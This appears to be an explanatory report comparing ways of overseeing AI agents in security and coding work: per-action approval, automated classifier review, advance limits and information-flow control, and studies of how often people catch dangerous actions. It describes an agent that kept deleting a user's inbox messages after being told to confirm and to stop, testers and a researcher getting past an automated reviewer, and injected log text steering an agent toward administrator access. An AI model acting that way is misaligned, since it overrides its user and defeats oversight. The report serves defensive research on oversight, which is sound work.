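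The low number of prompts does not show that the 713 approvals were right. To test the reviewer's accuracy, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI used mostly synthetic cases, since ordinary traffic contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of the overreach cases and 99.3 per cent of the main types of prompt injection. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2 per cent when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though the team considered most of those misses not serious. The team also reports that testers misled the reviewer in some cases, and does not claim that it protects against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make its request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox.

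### Independent tests

Nearly all of these figures come from companies reporting on their own products. Outsiders ran several of the tests, and only a developer can study real sessions at this scale, but Anthropic still commissioned the tests and published the numbers. When the new default was announced, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. Later that August, a security researcher got past auto mode in tests that *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) describes as small. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) concluded that agents exposed to attackers belong in a sandbox.

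A larger independent test also produced less favourable results. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 682 tasks that would cause harm if carried out carelessly. Harm followed in 14.8 per cent of tasks under auto mode and 19.7 per cent with no approval. In another 102 tasks, where the harm lay in a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 62.7 and 71.6 per cent. These figures do not measure the product as Anthropic ships it, because the classifier ran on an OpenAI model and the agent was a Chinese model. The runs without approval also used different surrounding software.

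Wu and colleagues' explanation does not depend on those choices. An innocent-looking command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, because its effect depends on files the reviewer has not read. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network off, and records what changed. A reviewing model then compares those changes with the task, and Caper restores the snapshot unless the model approves. Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, while keeping the same models, reduced the rate of harm in the 102 tasks from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent. Caper also rarely blocked harmless versions of the same commands.

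This is a promising fix for commands with local effects. It would help less in the login case, because the administrator role is managed in a system outside the workspace. Caper can record an attempt to contact that system, but it cannot test the grant and then reverse it.

### When instructions are ambiguous

Even a reviewer that knows exactly what a command will do has to decide whether the operator wanted it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier may let risky actions through when the user's intent is unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts about running software systems. In each prompt the user's goal is clear, but the exact target, the reach of the action or the level of risk is not. The agents' responses included 253 actions that changed something,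 and the researchers judged each against a known correct answer.

Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. Part of the reason is that 36.8 per cent of all the actions were file edits inside the project, which never go to the classifier. But among the actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the proper ones.

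Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17 per cent to the workload, and consider the two compatible. They wrote deliberately ambiguous prompts, while most everyday requests are clearer. They also ran the test in April 2026, before Anthropic published its work with Apollo and the new context checks. Still, security work may resemble AmPermBench more than ordinary programming does. An operator who tells an agent to "contain this" has a clear goal but may not yet know which machines are involved.

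Supporters of automated review can answer that the operator should define the scope more precisely, and that a person might misread the same vague request. The first point is good advice, but it moves some oversight work back to the operator. Supporters who make it also concede that review works best when somebody has set the limits beforehand.

### Who sets the criteria

Users can see and change at least some of the reviewer's criteria, which weakens another complaint, that the criteria are hidden and fixed. Auto mode's users can print its built-in rules with one command, edit them, list the destinations they trust, or require an approval prompt for particular commands. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's default policy along with its code, and both companies let organisations adapt the rules.

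However, the rules are ordinary prose that a model has to interpret, so reading them does not make the decisions predictable. Auto mode is also harder for outsiders to study than Auto-review. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, had to test it inside Claude Code because Anthropic has not released the source code. A developer's personal exception can override one of the organisation's soft rules, so a SOC that wants a firm limit needs a "never" rule, which takes effect before the classifier is consulted.

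### The decisions left to people

Auto mode has nonetheless spread quickly. After changing the default in Claude Code in August, Anthropic announced on October 22 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Interactive Claude Code sessions now usually start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law.

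Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and some customers do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of accounts that Anthropic chose to publish, describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto. He uses auto mode for much of his work investigating devices and auditing logs, but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production systems.

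That arrangement relies on the user remembering to switch. Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews changes to its own code more systematically, according to @IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？*, a Japanese trade-press report. A classifier rates each change as low, medium or high risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval, medium-risk changes need one person's approval, and high-risk changes need two people's. This comes closer to having people handle the exceptions than auto mode, which mostly brings in a person when the agent is stuck. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to reverse fell by over 40 per cent. The team was also automating other checks, so the classifier may not account for all of the improvement. The results may also not carry over to security-sensitive actions, because a faulty code change is easier to reverse than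 a leaked password.

In a SOC, many actions would still fall into the high-risk group, and reducing the number of prompts does not ensure that people answer the rest well. In Yan's comparison of three permission designs, participants with an automated reviewer still approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions that reached them as prompts.

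## The case for setting limits and agreeing plans in advance

Per-action approval and automated review both postpone the decision about administrator access until the agent asks for it, at two in the morning, after it has read the planted text. On the remaining view, the operator's main job is to decide before work starts what the agent may touch and roughly how it will proceed. Ordinary software then enforces that decision, so nobody has to judge the request under pressure.

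### Least privilege and enforced rules

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. Organisations rarely achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8 per cent of which had more access than they needed. The paper also gives the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one project. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them in every project its user can reach.

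Companies settled for giving employees broad roles because nobody could work out new permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this obstacle does not apply to agents, since their tasks arrive as text and software can compute the permissions as each one comes in. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable or manipulated it is. But withholding a credential prevents misuse of the access it grants only if the agent cannot get that access another way, such as through a tool that has broad credentials of its own.

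*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several places to apply the principle. In the login case, the operator could give the agent a log reader but no account-management tool, allow only the laptop and the week as inputs, and mask any passwords in the output. Any helper agent would get only the access its part of the task required.

Such limits have to be enforced outside the model. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", only for it to start deleting messages from her inbox anyway. It did not stop when she told it to. A standing rule enforced in software applies to every call, and a sandbox without a network connection stops a command from sending a file out even if the command looks harmless. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes adding short-lived credentials, which a separate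 service issues for each operation, so that a leaked one soon becomes useless.

Enforced rules can still go wrong. Yan's system uses a model to sort tools into categories such as spending or deleting, and its labels for the main action of 100 new tools matched human labels 90 per cent of the time. If the model puts a tool in the wrong category, the rule meant for that tool won't apply. Rules also settle a question in advance only when they are set to "allow" or "never", and the participants in Yan's study chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

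The access an agent needs also depends on how it goes about the task. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, express this as a search for a plan $\pi$ such that

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{and} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

Let $\Pi_q(g)$ be the set of plans that achieve goal $g$ to an acceptable quality $q$, $A(\pi)$ the set of permissions that plan $\pi$ needs, and $G$ the set of permissions the operator has granted. Suppose the agent wants to know whether an intruder tried other accounts. It could search the login records it already has permission to read, or take the administrator role and inspect every account. An operator who sees only the second plan cannot tell that the task can be done without the administrator role.

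### Information-flow control

An agent can do harm with tools it legitimately needs. For example, an agent allowed to read logs and send messages can send a log to the wrong person. Information-flow control labels data by where it came from and who may see it, and checks the labels before each tool call.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources takes the stricter label, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. Two policies then cover most cases:

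- **Trusted action:** a consequential call runs only if the agent decided on it without exposure to untrusted data.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data runs only if every recipient may read that data.

If a tool call violates the policy, software blocks it or refers it to a person. Under these rules, an agent that reads one untrusted log entry can't take any further consequential action on its own. Some systems therefore hide untrusted text from the model that plans the work. They store the text under a name, and a second, isolated model answers questions about it.

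*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) goes further by having a planner write the whole plan before any tool runs. Software then checks every flow in the plan, and the program that executes it cannot add, remove or reorder steps. SPA also checks the inputs, because a plan to pay an invoice can be correct while the invoice contains an attacker's account number. Similarly, a plan to "block the address in the suspicious entry" would let whoever wrote the entry choose the address.

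### The suspicious login with limits in place

Suppose the operator keeps the read-only scope, marks all log text as untrusted, and adds three standing rules. The agent may never change access rights. It must ask before isolating a machine and before reading another employee's log. Its actions would then divide as follows.

| Action the agent attempts | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read more of the accountant's log from the past week | Runs | It is within scope and changes nothing |
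| Post its findings to the SOC's case file | Runs | Everyone with access to the file may read the log |
| Read a colleague's laptop log | Reaches the operator | An "ask" rule covers it |
| Isolate the accountant's laptop | Reaches the operator | An "ask" rule covers it, and the agent has read untrusted text |
| Send the log to an outside address | Blocked | The recipient may not read it |
| Give itself the administrator role | Blocked | A "never" rule covers it, and the agent holds no suitable credential |

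The intruder might still use the planted text to mislead the agent into reporting that the login was harmless. That report would reach the case file because the agent is allowed to post its findings there. The system can label the findings as untrusted, but somebody still has to check them.

### Research proposals and commercial products

Most products offer much less than this. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals that let individual users set permissions, and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They looked at how users specify permissions and how the system translates these into an internal policy and enforces it.

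Six of the research proposals let users write permissions in ordinary language, and five require no input from users and predict a policy from the task. Others use security labels, structured rules or fixed options like those on a phone, and one accepts any program the user writes. A model usually translates ordinary-language permissions into the policy, and may misinterpret them. Nine proposals avoid translation, at least in some settings, by enforcing exactly what the user specified.

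Michael and Roesner judged the proposals on three aims: low effort for the user, a formally defined policy, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. Twelve proposals keep effort low, eleven define policies formally and twelve enforce them predictably, but none does all three. None comes with a proof that its enforcement software works correctly. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which is a serious gap in a method that relies on early decisions.

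Commercial agents do better on later changes but worse on nearly everything else. They tended either to ask for approval constantly or to leave decisions to a model the user could barely control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no permission settings. Codex had a clear switch for automated review, but it applied to every tool in the session.

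An operator who sets a limit in advance needs to know that the product will apply it. In the Claude chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" sometimes ran without approval. Claude created an email draft this way, and Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on July 2. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept its access to a folder whenever the user reopened an old session, and offered no way to revoke it. These products change quickly and may behave differently now.

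### Elastic least privilege

Fixed limits have an obvious drawback, which is that the next task may need more access. Parkinson and colleagues propose limits that stretch for a while and then return. An agent starts with a small baseline of access. Its owner decides the most it can ever acquire, and the organisation's security team sets a ceiling of combinations it may never hold. Anything above the baseline is a lease that expires automatically, and the agent pays for it from a budget that refills over time. The rate at which it pays is

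$$\rho = s \sum_{g} h_g w_g$$

In this formula, $w_g$ is the power of grant $g$. In the example, $w_g$ is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and stronger grants have shorter leases (60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing). The factor $h_g$ rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier $s$ rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination, chiefly the mix of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. It is 1.5 when one of these is present and 3 when two are, and the system always refuses the third. The count includes everything the session has touched, so giving access back does not reset it.

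The agent sees how many units each option would use before it chooses. In a worked example, it reads some code to diagnose a fault, asks for write access only after finding the fix, and returns both grants early, using 93 units in total. Holding both grants for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

If the budget runs out, all the extra access lapses. A request the budget cannot support goes to the owner, along with any others that are waiting. Parkinson and colleagues want the accompanying explanation to come from the system's own records of the task, the access requested and the data already touched, because an attacker may control what the agent says about itself. They simulated an agent that follows a planted instruction and asks for private projects one after another. It gained access to eight before the budget could not support another request. The owner then saw a single request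 for 22 private projects during a task that only involved summarising issues. The ceiling stopped the agent from publishing what it had read.

Parkinson and colleagues present a design and an illustrative simulation, with settings chosen to make the design's behaviour visible. Their mathematical guarantees assume that all of the agent's access passes through the system and that every tool is labelled correctly. Nobody has yet shown that agents will choose cheaper access when they see the prices, or that owners decide better when requests come with an explanation.

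The ceiling would also be awkward in a SOC. The agent in the login case reads sensitive records and attacker-written text within minutes, so the system would refuse it the administrator role and stop it from isolating the laptop. The proposed remedy is either a single-use exception approved by the owner or a handover of cleaned-up data to a separate session. Investigations might need exceptions so often that the exceptions became ordinary approval prompts. Leases also offer limited protection, because administrator access at the example settings would last just under seven minutes, which is ample time to alter accounts or copy data. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this, and would put irreversible actions under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

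### Measuring autonomy

Setting limits and agreeing plans in advance should reduce the number of approvals needed later, and Kolluri and colleagues propose a way to measure this. They define autonomy as the share of consequential actions an agent can take without human approval while security is preserved. In practice, they count the approvals needed across all the tasks an agent completes, and calculate the share of tasks it completes with at most $k$ approvals each. When $k = 0$, this is the share of tasks the agent completes without any approvals.

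The paper that introduced Prudentia, a system for securing AI agents, reports tests on the AgentDojo suite using o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. An agent that needed approval for every consequential action required 48.2 approvals on average over the whole suite, and completed 24.3 per cent of tasks without any. Adding basic information-flow control reduced the approvals to 32.4 at the same overall completion rate, and raised the share of tasks completed without approval to 35.5 per cent. Prudentia, which also tells the planner what the policies are, needed about a third as many approvals as the first agent and completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without any.

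Prudentia asks the user fewer questions partly because it can ask them to endorse a source instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, it can ask once whether the email is trustworthy, where another system would ask about each job. This works well for a message from a colleague. In the login case, however, endorsing the log would make the intruder's text trusted and let the agent act on it, so a careless endorsement could do more harm than careless approval of a single action.

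Kolluri and colleagues also assumed that a person would stop any malicious action that reached them, and they counted approvals on tasks without attacks. On another test suite, Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack, but the tasks were posting comments and upvoting posts, which the agent could do without reading untrusted text. Investigating an intrusion mostly means reading such text.

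### How developers divide the work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started.

Some developers spent a long time writing standing instructions and lists of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little real control either way. Developers also planned with the agent, drafting a design, splitting it into small pieces and sometimes writing the crucial part themselves. They found it hard to know how much detail to give, since the agent could miss requirements that seemed too obvious to mention.

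Developers rarely monitored the agent as it worked. Small tasks finished quickly, and developers mostly glanced at the agent's progress or noticed when it was taking unusually long. They put far more effort into reviewing the work afterwards, by reading the changed code and running tests. This was tiring because they had not written the code and had to read it all again after each correction.

To save time, many people treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. That is risky when the plan is only text in a conversation, because the agent can depart from it. Relying on the plan would be safer with a system like SPA, which executes exactly the plan it has checked. Even then, agreeing a plan helps only if operators reject bad plans more reliably than they reject bad commands.

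Later review suits code, which is easy to change back, but it cannot undo a leak, so an effective control on secrets has to apply before the agent sends them. Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of withdrawing access depends on how far an operation has got. Withdrawal prevents future reads, but copies the agent has already made need separate controls, and a request it has already submitted may still go through unless the receiving service cancels it. If the agent sends an intruder a password, a reviewer can change it the next morning, but the intruder may have used it overnight to copy the payroll records.

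### When early rules do not fit

The main objection is that nobody knows at the start what the agent will need. An agent investigating an intrusion, for example, often has to read one machine's log to learn which other machine matters. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. With OpenAI's older GPT-4o model and no defence, the agent completed 53 per cent of them. With a defence that selects the permitted tools at the start, it completed 8 per cent, and it usually failed because the defence had removed a tool it later needed. It completed none with CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program, and 30 per cent with DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can revise its limits.

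Strict checks also reduce the share of simpler tasks that agents complete. Li and colleagues count only 6 tasks out of 97 in AgentDojo that require any replanning. SPA reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53 to 29 per cent when Girrens and Wang turned on its information-flow checks. The drop came mainly from legitimate tasks in which an action depends on outside data, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

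Having a model write the limits does not solve the problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports evidence that leading models both withhold access a task needs and grant access it does not need.

In response, Zhou and Zhang propose authorising access in stages. The operator first allows limited exploration, which may need less access than acting on the results. The agent then looks for a plan within its existing permissions, and any expansion requires a separate request. When *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, refuses access, it shows the user exactly which permission is missing, so the user can add only that one.

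AgentDyn does not test this reply. Its agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish their tasks without asking. The low scores therefore apply when the limits are wrong and nobody is available to change them, whereas a SOC has an operator on shift.

Staged authorisation still requires the operator to make some decisions during the investigation, such as whether the agent may read a colleague's log, because the operator cannot predict which logs will matter. But the operator can decide beforehand to deny the agent the administrator role, since an agent that reads text written by an intruder should not control every employee's account.

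## How often people catch a dangerous action

Human approval, automated review that falls back on prompting a person, and advance limits with "ask" rules all send some requests to a person, and all rely on that person to refuse the harmful ones. Researchers have only recently measured how often people who supervise AI agents do so, and most of the results are poor.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

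In the largest controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered approval prompts as they went. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

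Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. With this many testers, the margin of error on the human figure is about two percentage points.

The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than following the same people as they tired. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, they might have missed the command at any point. Anthropic does not say how it chose when each tester would see the command.

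Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode and the testers both caught 137 commands, at least one of them caught 943, and neither caught 110. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the testers and auto mode had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. The commands that auto mode missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

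The calculation assumes that testers would have behaved the same way if they had seen only what auto mode allowed. With fewer prompts, they might have been more attentive, or less attentive because they trusted the software.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and because they worked in a disposable environment, they could reasonably have thought that a destructive command would hurt nobody. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It reports an unsafe approval rate of 86.4 per cent but no approval rate for harmless commands to compare it with, and it does not say how many different commands it used. The testers' background is also slightly unclear, since Anthropic describes them as professional testers in the text and as paid developers in its chart.

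A more important limit for security work is that the command's text alone showed it was dangerous. Testers didn't need the local knowledge an operator can have, such as where the accountant is travelling, and they had none because the environment was unfamiliar. The experiment is good evidence that people stop reading routine prompts, but it provides little evidence about how well a responsible operator would judge a rare request about systems they know.

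### What approval rates can and cannot show

In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. They may well do so, but you can't tell from the approval rate alone. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. An operator who stops all ten and wrongly refuses 20 safe requests has approved 97 per cent, and so has an operator who stops only one of the ten and wrongly refuses 29 safe requests.

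In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the overall approval rate is

$$A = \pi U + (1-\pi)L$$

where $U$ is the unsafe approval rate and $L$ the legitimate approval rate. When harmful requests are rare, $\pi$ is close to zero and $A$ depends almost entirely on $L$. A company could therefore watch its overall approval rate for years and learn almost nothing about $U$.

Approval rates are also a poor guide to what people want. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that tool makers should be careful about treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust.

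In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve actions this way than those who knew of none (70 per cent compared with 43 per cent). This may be because heavier users hear about more incidents, although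 the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who read the line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or the reading of secrets without close review.

These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, though people have little reason to exaggerate how careless they are. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and automated ones.

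Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This shows that people who rarely refuse a command don't passively accept everything the agent proposes, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to agree plans in advance.

But a user may reject a plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem, without having noticed any danger. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked why developers stepped in while an agent was working, 65 per cent said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. A user could reject 39 per cent of plans for reasons unrelated to security and still approve every plan that contained a security risk. To measure how often users catch dangerous actions, researchers would have to put harmful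 steps into some plans and count how many users objected.

### Active checking that misses the defect

People can also miss a problem while they are looking for one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the fault. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

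Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The researchers traced where the checking failed. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the automatic checks. In 40 they examined a risk connected to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised it in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two more tasks by other routes. In most failures, participants had done something that looked like oversight, often rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work.

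In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived (79 per cent), participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was nearly the same whether they had caught the defect (4.30) or missed it (4.12), so asking "Are you sure?" on an approval screen would do little to identify missed defects. Asking how thoroughly people had checked was somewhat more useful, if each person's answer was compared with their own usual rating. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught.

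Participants also wore glasses that tracked their gaze. Overall, those who resolved a defect moved their eyes between fewer points per minute than those who did not (147 compared with 167), but the pattern reversed among the 16 who caught one defect and missed one. Heart and breathing measurements did not separate good checking from bad either, so an employer would gain little by monitoring operators' eyes or pulses.

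Time spent on a task was a clearer sign of whether participants dealt with the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the longer tasks not typing. Part of the extra time went to repairing the defects they found.

People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Results also improved from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did, though practice may explain some of that.

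The 39 per cent figure is specific to these defects. Success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, and finding a fault in a short program differs from judging a request for administrator access. The way the checking failed probably does apply to such requests. An operator in the login case might open the log, confirm that the agent's commands ran without errors, and confidently approve the request without asking whether the investigation needs that access.

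### Supervising an agent compared with doing the task alone

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do worse because an agent is involved, which these studies do not show. It used dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. The 22 participants each completed eight tasks alone on mock websites. In another eight, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and could let it continue or skip the task if they disagreed with it. Every website contained one of 16 dark patterns.

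Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation 72 per cent of the time when working alone and 85 per cent when overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight reduced the risk in 14 of 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. About 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so one person's choice changes a pattern's rate by roughly nine percentage points.

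When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The supervisors did worst on those five.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
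| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

On the other 11 patterns, the high scores may be due more to Operator than to the people supervising it. On these five, where Operator tended to leave the decision to a person, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for people working alone.

Much of the gain came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and this counted as avoiding the dark pattern even if they had not noticed the pattern. Since every website contained a dark pattern, the study cannot show how often participants would have stopped a harmless task.

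Supervisors also noticed manipulation less often, reporting nothing manipulative in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. An investigating agent would narrow an operator's view in a similar way, by presenting the log entries it has selected as relevant.

### Why rare attacks are easy to miss

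All these experiments contain far more danger than real work does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as signal detection, in which a person searches for cues to a problem and decides whether there are enough of them to act. The theory separates how well people can tell harmful requests from proper ones, called sensitivity, from how much evidence they want before refusing, called the criterion:

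$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful requests the operator refuses, $F$ is the share of proper requests they refuse, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a lenient operator refuses 50 per cent of harmful requests and 2 per cent of proper ones, while a strict operator refuses 85 per cent and 15 per cent. They can tell the requests apart about equally well, with sensitivities $d'$ of 2.05 and 2.07. But the lenient operator wants more evidence before refusing, so their criterion $c$ is 1.03, compared with 0 for the strict operator.

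People seem less willing to report a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as finding a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets became rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a baggage experiment in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

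The figure of 1.8 may be too high, because reading a command differs from searching an image and smaller studies reported larger shifts. It could also be too low, because few of the experiments tested targets that appeared less than 1 per cent of the time, and real attacks on a company's agents may be much rarer than that.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game in which players expected threats and made 409,000 decisions to approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34 per cent of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66 per cent of them, nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The commands and the people were different, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to threats being more common and expected in the game.

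The game also recorded false alarms, which Anthropic's experiment did not report. In 45 per cent of cases, players blocked a harmless command that deletes old build files. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Seven per cent approved everything. The threat players missed most often was a command that ran a script with a harmless-sounding name, and 65 per cent approved it. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside address.

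If rarity mainly makes operators need more evidence before they report an attack, those who miss attacks may still be able to recognise them, and making danger seem more common could help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays, each followed by feedback, raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. The extra displays helped in both versions of the task. For about half the students, they were scattered through the task and all contained a T, so a quarter of all displays had one. For the other students, they came in a single block and half contained a T.

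In later experiments in the same paper, the improvement came from making targets seem common and was largely confined to targets that resembled the extra ones. By that reasoning, an operator who practises on password requests may get no better at noticing a request to delete logs.

Feedback can also do harm. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they were right, probably because they kept hearing that nothing had been there. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) reports a field experiment on a medical labelling platform. Epping and Caplin kept abnormal blood cells at 20 per cent of the real work but varied how often they appeared among the examples that came with feedback. Balanced examples reduced misses, and so did asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. For a SOC, this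 suggests giving operators feedback on test requests but not on routine approvals.

### How an organisation can test its own operators

Airports already test screeners on the job with Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. Screeners get immediate feedback when they spot one. According to Becker and colleagues, those whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take further training.

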